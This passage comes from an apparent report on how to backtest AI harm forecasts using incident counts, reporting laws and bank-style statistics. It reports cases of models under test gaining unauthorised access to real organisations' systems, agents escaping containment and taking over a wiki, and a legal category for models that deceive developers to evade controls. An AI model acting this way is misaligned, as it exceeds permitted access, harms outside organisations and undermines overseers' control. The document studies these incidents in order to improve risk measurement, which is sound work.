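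Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Because there is no settled method yet for measuring this risk, Cotra wants developers and outside investigators to publish much more concrete evidence. On this view, demanding a probability of catastrophe would mostly produce invented numbers. That is a good objection to numerical forecasts of the worst outcomes, but it is weaker for incidents that are common enough to count, such as unauthorised access and data leaks. Developers could start forecasting those now.

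### Incidents during tests in 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

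A score that estimates harm should cover incidents like these, but most scores would exclude them by definition. Scores for a released product cover use by customers, and these incidents happened in testing. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. If the isolation had worked, evaluators would probably have treated the same actions as evidence of skill and recorded no harm. The incidents are also consistent with a verdict that catastrophic risk is low, because none of them was a catastrophe. They would have tested a forecast of how often models enter outside systems without permission, if that forecast covered the developer's own tests.

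#### How the search affects the count

Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have had internet access. It later discovered that this scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

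The rate of incidents depends heavily on which transcripts count as exposure. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is lower by a factor of more than 2,500, mostly because the wider search included many transcripts in which the model probably had no way to reach an outside system. The first is closer to the risk when a model in a cybersecurity test has internet access by mistake, but neither rate measures the risk in ordinary use.

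The January incident also shows that an incident can be recorded long after it happens. A backtest of the first quarter of 2026 run in April would have missed it, because Anthropic did not find it until August. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki for months before the public did. An evaluator therefore has to wait before treating a period's count as final, or estimate how many of its incidents are not yet on record.

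All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner. Most statistical tests of a count assume that incidents are independent, so they would treat these as four separate pieces of evidence. If one faulty setup made all four possible, an evaluator can learn less from them about how often such faults occur than from four independent incidents, but still has four observations of how a model behaves once the fault is there.

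Other developers had similar incidents. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its model development in August after an agent under test hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The total depends on how an incident is defined. In an article published the same day as Anthropic's assessment, Moody counted three major incidents in which agents escaped containment, at least two of which are not among Anthropic's four.

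### Public incident records

Outsiders cannot search a developer's transcripts, so they have to rely on public records and legal reporting duties. The main records differ in what they include:

- The AI Incident Database contains more than 1,000 incidents. Its editors accept alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system, and they group all the reports of one event together.
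- The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds events by scanning news articles automatically. It distinguishes incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have done so.
- The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. It adds information about those incidents but is not an independent count of them.

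These records are useful for learning which kinds of harm occur. To backtest a score, an evaluator also needs to know how the number of entries relates to the risk. The expected number of entries is

$$\text{recorded incidents} = n \, p \, q$$

where $n$ is the exposure, $p$ is the chance of an incident per use and $q$ is the chance that an incident gets into the record. A score that estimates harm is a claim about $p$, but the databases report neither $n$ nor $q$. If the number of entries doubles in a year, people may be using AI twice as much, each use may be twice as risky, or journalists may be paying more attention.

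Comparisons between products have the same problem. Suppose one chatbot has eight recorded incidents in 800 million conversations and another has two in 50 million. The second has a quarter as many recorded incidents but four times the rate per conversation. If journalists notice half of the first chatbot's incidents because it is famous, but only a tenth of the second's, the second's true rate is twenty times the first's.

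Some kinds of harm are also more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot's offensive reply to a celebrity is likely to reach the news. A company whose agent deletes a customer file may fix the problem quietly, and someone who follows bad medical advice may never connect it with their illness. A score that fits the public record well could therefore be badly wrong about private or delayed harms.

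Duplicates can inflate an incident count, since one event may produce dozens of articles with different headlines. When a single flaw harms many people, an evaluator could count one incident for the flaw or one for each victim, so the forecast has to include a rule for which to use.

#### Changing models

Developers often update a product several times a year, so an incident may involve a different version from the one the forecast described. Many news reports name the product but not the version. Banks have a similar problem because their positions change as they trade during the day. Basel rules therefore require them to calculate both their actual profit or loss and what it would have been if they had kept the previous day's positions. The backtest counts exceptions separately for each and uses the larger count.

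A developer could do something similar by keeping the old version and running it on a sample of later conversations. The results would show whether the forecast was right for the version it described, while the recorded incidents would show whether users faced more risk than the developer had said. But replaying conversations would show only what the old version would have said or done, not the harm that would have followed.

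#### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

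California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law covers the following:

- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury;
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury;
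- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

These duties should raise $q$ for the most severe incidents, because developers no longer choose whether to disclose them. But the thresholds are high, so there will be few reports. The California definition would probably not cover Anthropic's four incidents unless someone was hurt or the models had deceived Anthropic. Neither law requires a developer to report the number of conversations or agent hours during which an incident could have happened, so regulators will receive incident counts without exposure data.

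### What a count can detect

Even a complete record may contain too few incidents to test a score. Suppose a developer wants to show that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10 million, the chance of no failures in $n$ conversations would be about $e^{-n/10{,}000{,}000}$. This falls to 5% when

$$n = 10{,}000{,}000 \times \ln 20 \approx 30{,}000{,}000$$

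The developer therefore needs 30 million conversations without a failure to support the claim at 95% confidence. After one failure the number rises to about 47 million, and after two to about 63 million. A system that is twice as safe as claimed has only a 22% chance of getting through 30 million conversations without a failure, so a developer with a good system should plan for a longer test.

A popular chatbot may reach 30 million conversations quickly, but someone still has to find out whether each one led to harm. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the developer needs 60 million conversations. Getting enough uses is harder for an agent that runs a power station or a laboratory, because one version may never have 30 million comparable uses.

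Testing a forecast that has already been published is also difficult. Suppose a score implies one incident a year and the truth is two. If incidents are independent and the score is right, there is an 8% chance of three or more in a year and a 1.9% chance of four or more. A test with a false alarm rate of at most 5% therefore has to wait for four. With a true average of two, four or more occur in only 14% of years:

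| Incidents the score implies | Count needed to reject it | False alarm rate | Chance of detection if the truth is double | Chance of detection if the truth is five times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 14% | 73% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% | over 99% |
| 10 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% | over 99% |

One year of incident records can reveal a gross error in a score, but not a moderate one. To have a good chance of detecting that the true incident rate is double the forecast, an evaluator needs a record long enough that the forecast total is about ten incidents. If the forecast is one incident a year, that takes ten years, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

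These figures hold only if the record is complete. If it includes only half of all incidents, a true rate of two a year produces an average of one entry a year, which matches the score's prediction. The chance of detecting the error then falls from 14% to 1.9%, the same as the false alarm rate, and a longer record doesn't help.

Forecasting total harm per week instead of counting rare incidents would provide more observations, but still fewer than banks have. With 52 weekly forecasts of VaR at 99%, Basel's method for setting the zones would start the amber zone at two exceptions, or two weeks in which harm exceeded the forecast. A correct score would reach the amber zone in about 10% of years, much as a correct bank model does. If exceptions were three times as frequent as they should be, the score would reach it in 46% of years, compared with 87% for a bank model with the same error rate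 and daily forecasts.

A passed backtest is also weak evidence because, as Nolde and Ziegel note, the test may have little chance of detecting the errors that matter. When a score implies one incident a year, the chance of a year with no incidents is 37% if the score is right and 14% if the true rate is double. A year with no incidents therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of only about 2.7.

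The shortage of data also limits comparisons between two forecasts. In the simulation by Fissler and colleagues described earlier, a comparative test with 250 observations identified the better method about 87% of the time, but the losses in that simulation varied every day. When almost every observation is zero, two forecasts of different incident rates receive similar penalties until several incidents have occurred.

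### Getting more evidence from the record

#### Near misses and less severe incidents

Evaluators can count near misses, which are more common than the harm they care about. For an agent, these might include harmful actions that a reviewer blocked. If one near miss in 1,000 leads to a serious incident, a serious incident rate of 1 in 10 million corresponds to a near-miss rate of 1 in 10,000. Evaluators then need only 30,000 conversations without a near miss to support the claim that serious incidents are that rare.

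This method assumes that the ratio of near misses to serious incidents is known and stays at 1,000 to one. Better safeguards could raise the ratio by stopping more incidents at the last moment. A more capable model could lower it if its attempts were less frequent but more likely to succeed. If the true ratio is 100 to one, the estimated risk is ten times too low.

Lowering the severity threshold works similarly. Under the Basel rules, banks backtest individual trading desks at the 97.5% level as well as at 99%, which raises the expected number of exceptions in a year from 2.5 to 6.25. The test at 97.5% is good evidence about that level, but using it to judge much larger losses requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Suppose a record contains 100 incidents that each cost more than 10,000 dollars, and losses follow a power law. About one of the 100 should cost more than a million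 dollars if the exponent is 1, and about six if it is 0.6, which is in the range Chen and Wang collected for cyber incidents.

#### Pooling across models

Ten developers whose scores each imply one incident a year could combine their records, giving a pooled forecast of ten incidents a year. If all the true rates are double the forecasts, one year of pooled data has an 84% chance of revealing it. Pooling could work well for a regulator who wants to know whether the industry's scores are generally too optimistic.

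Pooling is much worse than testing each system separately at identifying one bad score. If nine scores are correct and the tenth system has five times as many incidents as forecast, the pooled test detects a problem 33% of the time, compared with 73% for a test of that system alone. Accurate or overcautious scores can hide one that understates risk. Pooling also assumes that developers define and record incidents the same way, and that incidents are independent. Models that share a pretrained base can have the same weaknesses, so one new attack could cause incidents at several companies in the same month and make correct scores look wrong.

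#### Estimating the missing incidents

An evaluator can estimate how many incidents are missing from a record by comparing two searches. Suppose one search finds 20 incidents, another finds 30, and 10 are in both. The second search found half of the first search's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of about 60.

The estimate requires the searches to be independent. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend largely on news coverage, so an incident that never reached the news is likely to be missing from both. The two databases will therefore overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimated total will be too low. Comparing a public database with developers' confidential reports to a regulator would be better, because a company can know about an incident that no journalist has noticed.

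All these methods depend on developers recording problems that they could ignore. If every near miss counts against a developer's score, its staff have a reason to look for fewer of them. As a safeguard modeled on Basel's treatment of missing data, a regulator could require developers to search a fixed sample of transcripts for near misses each month, and could count any month without a search as a failed forecast.
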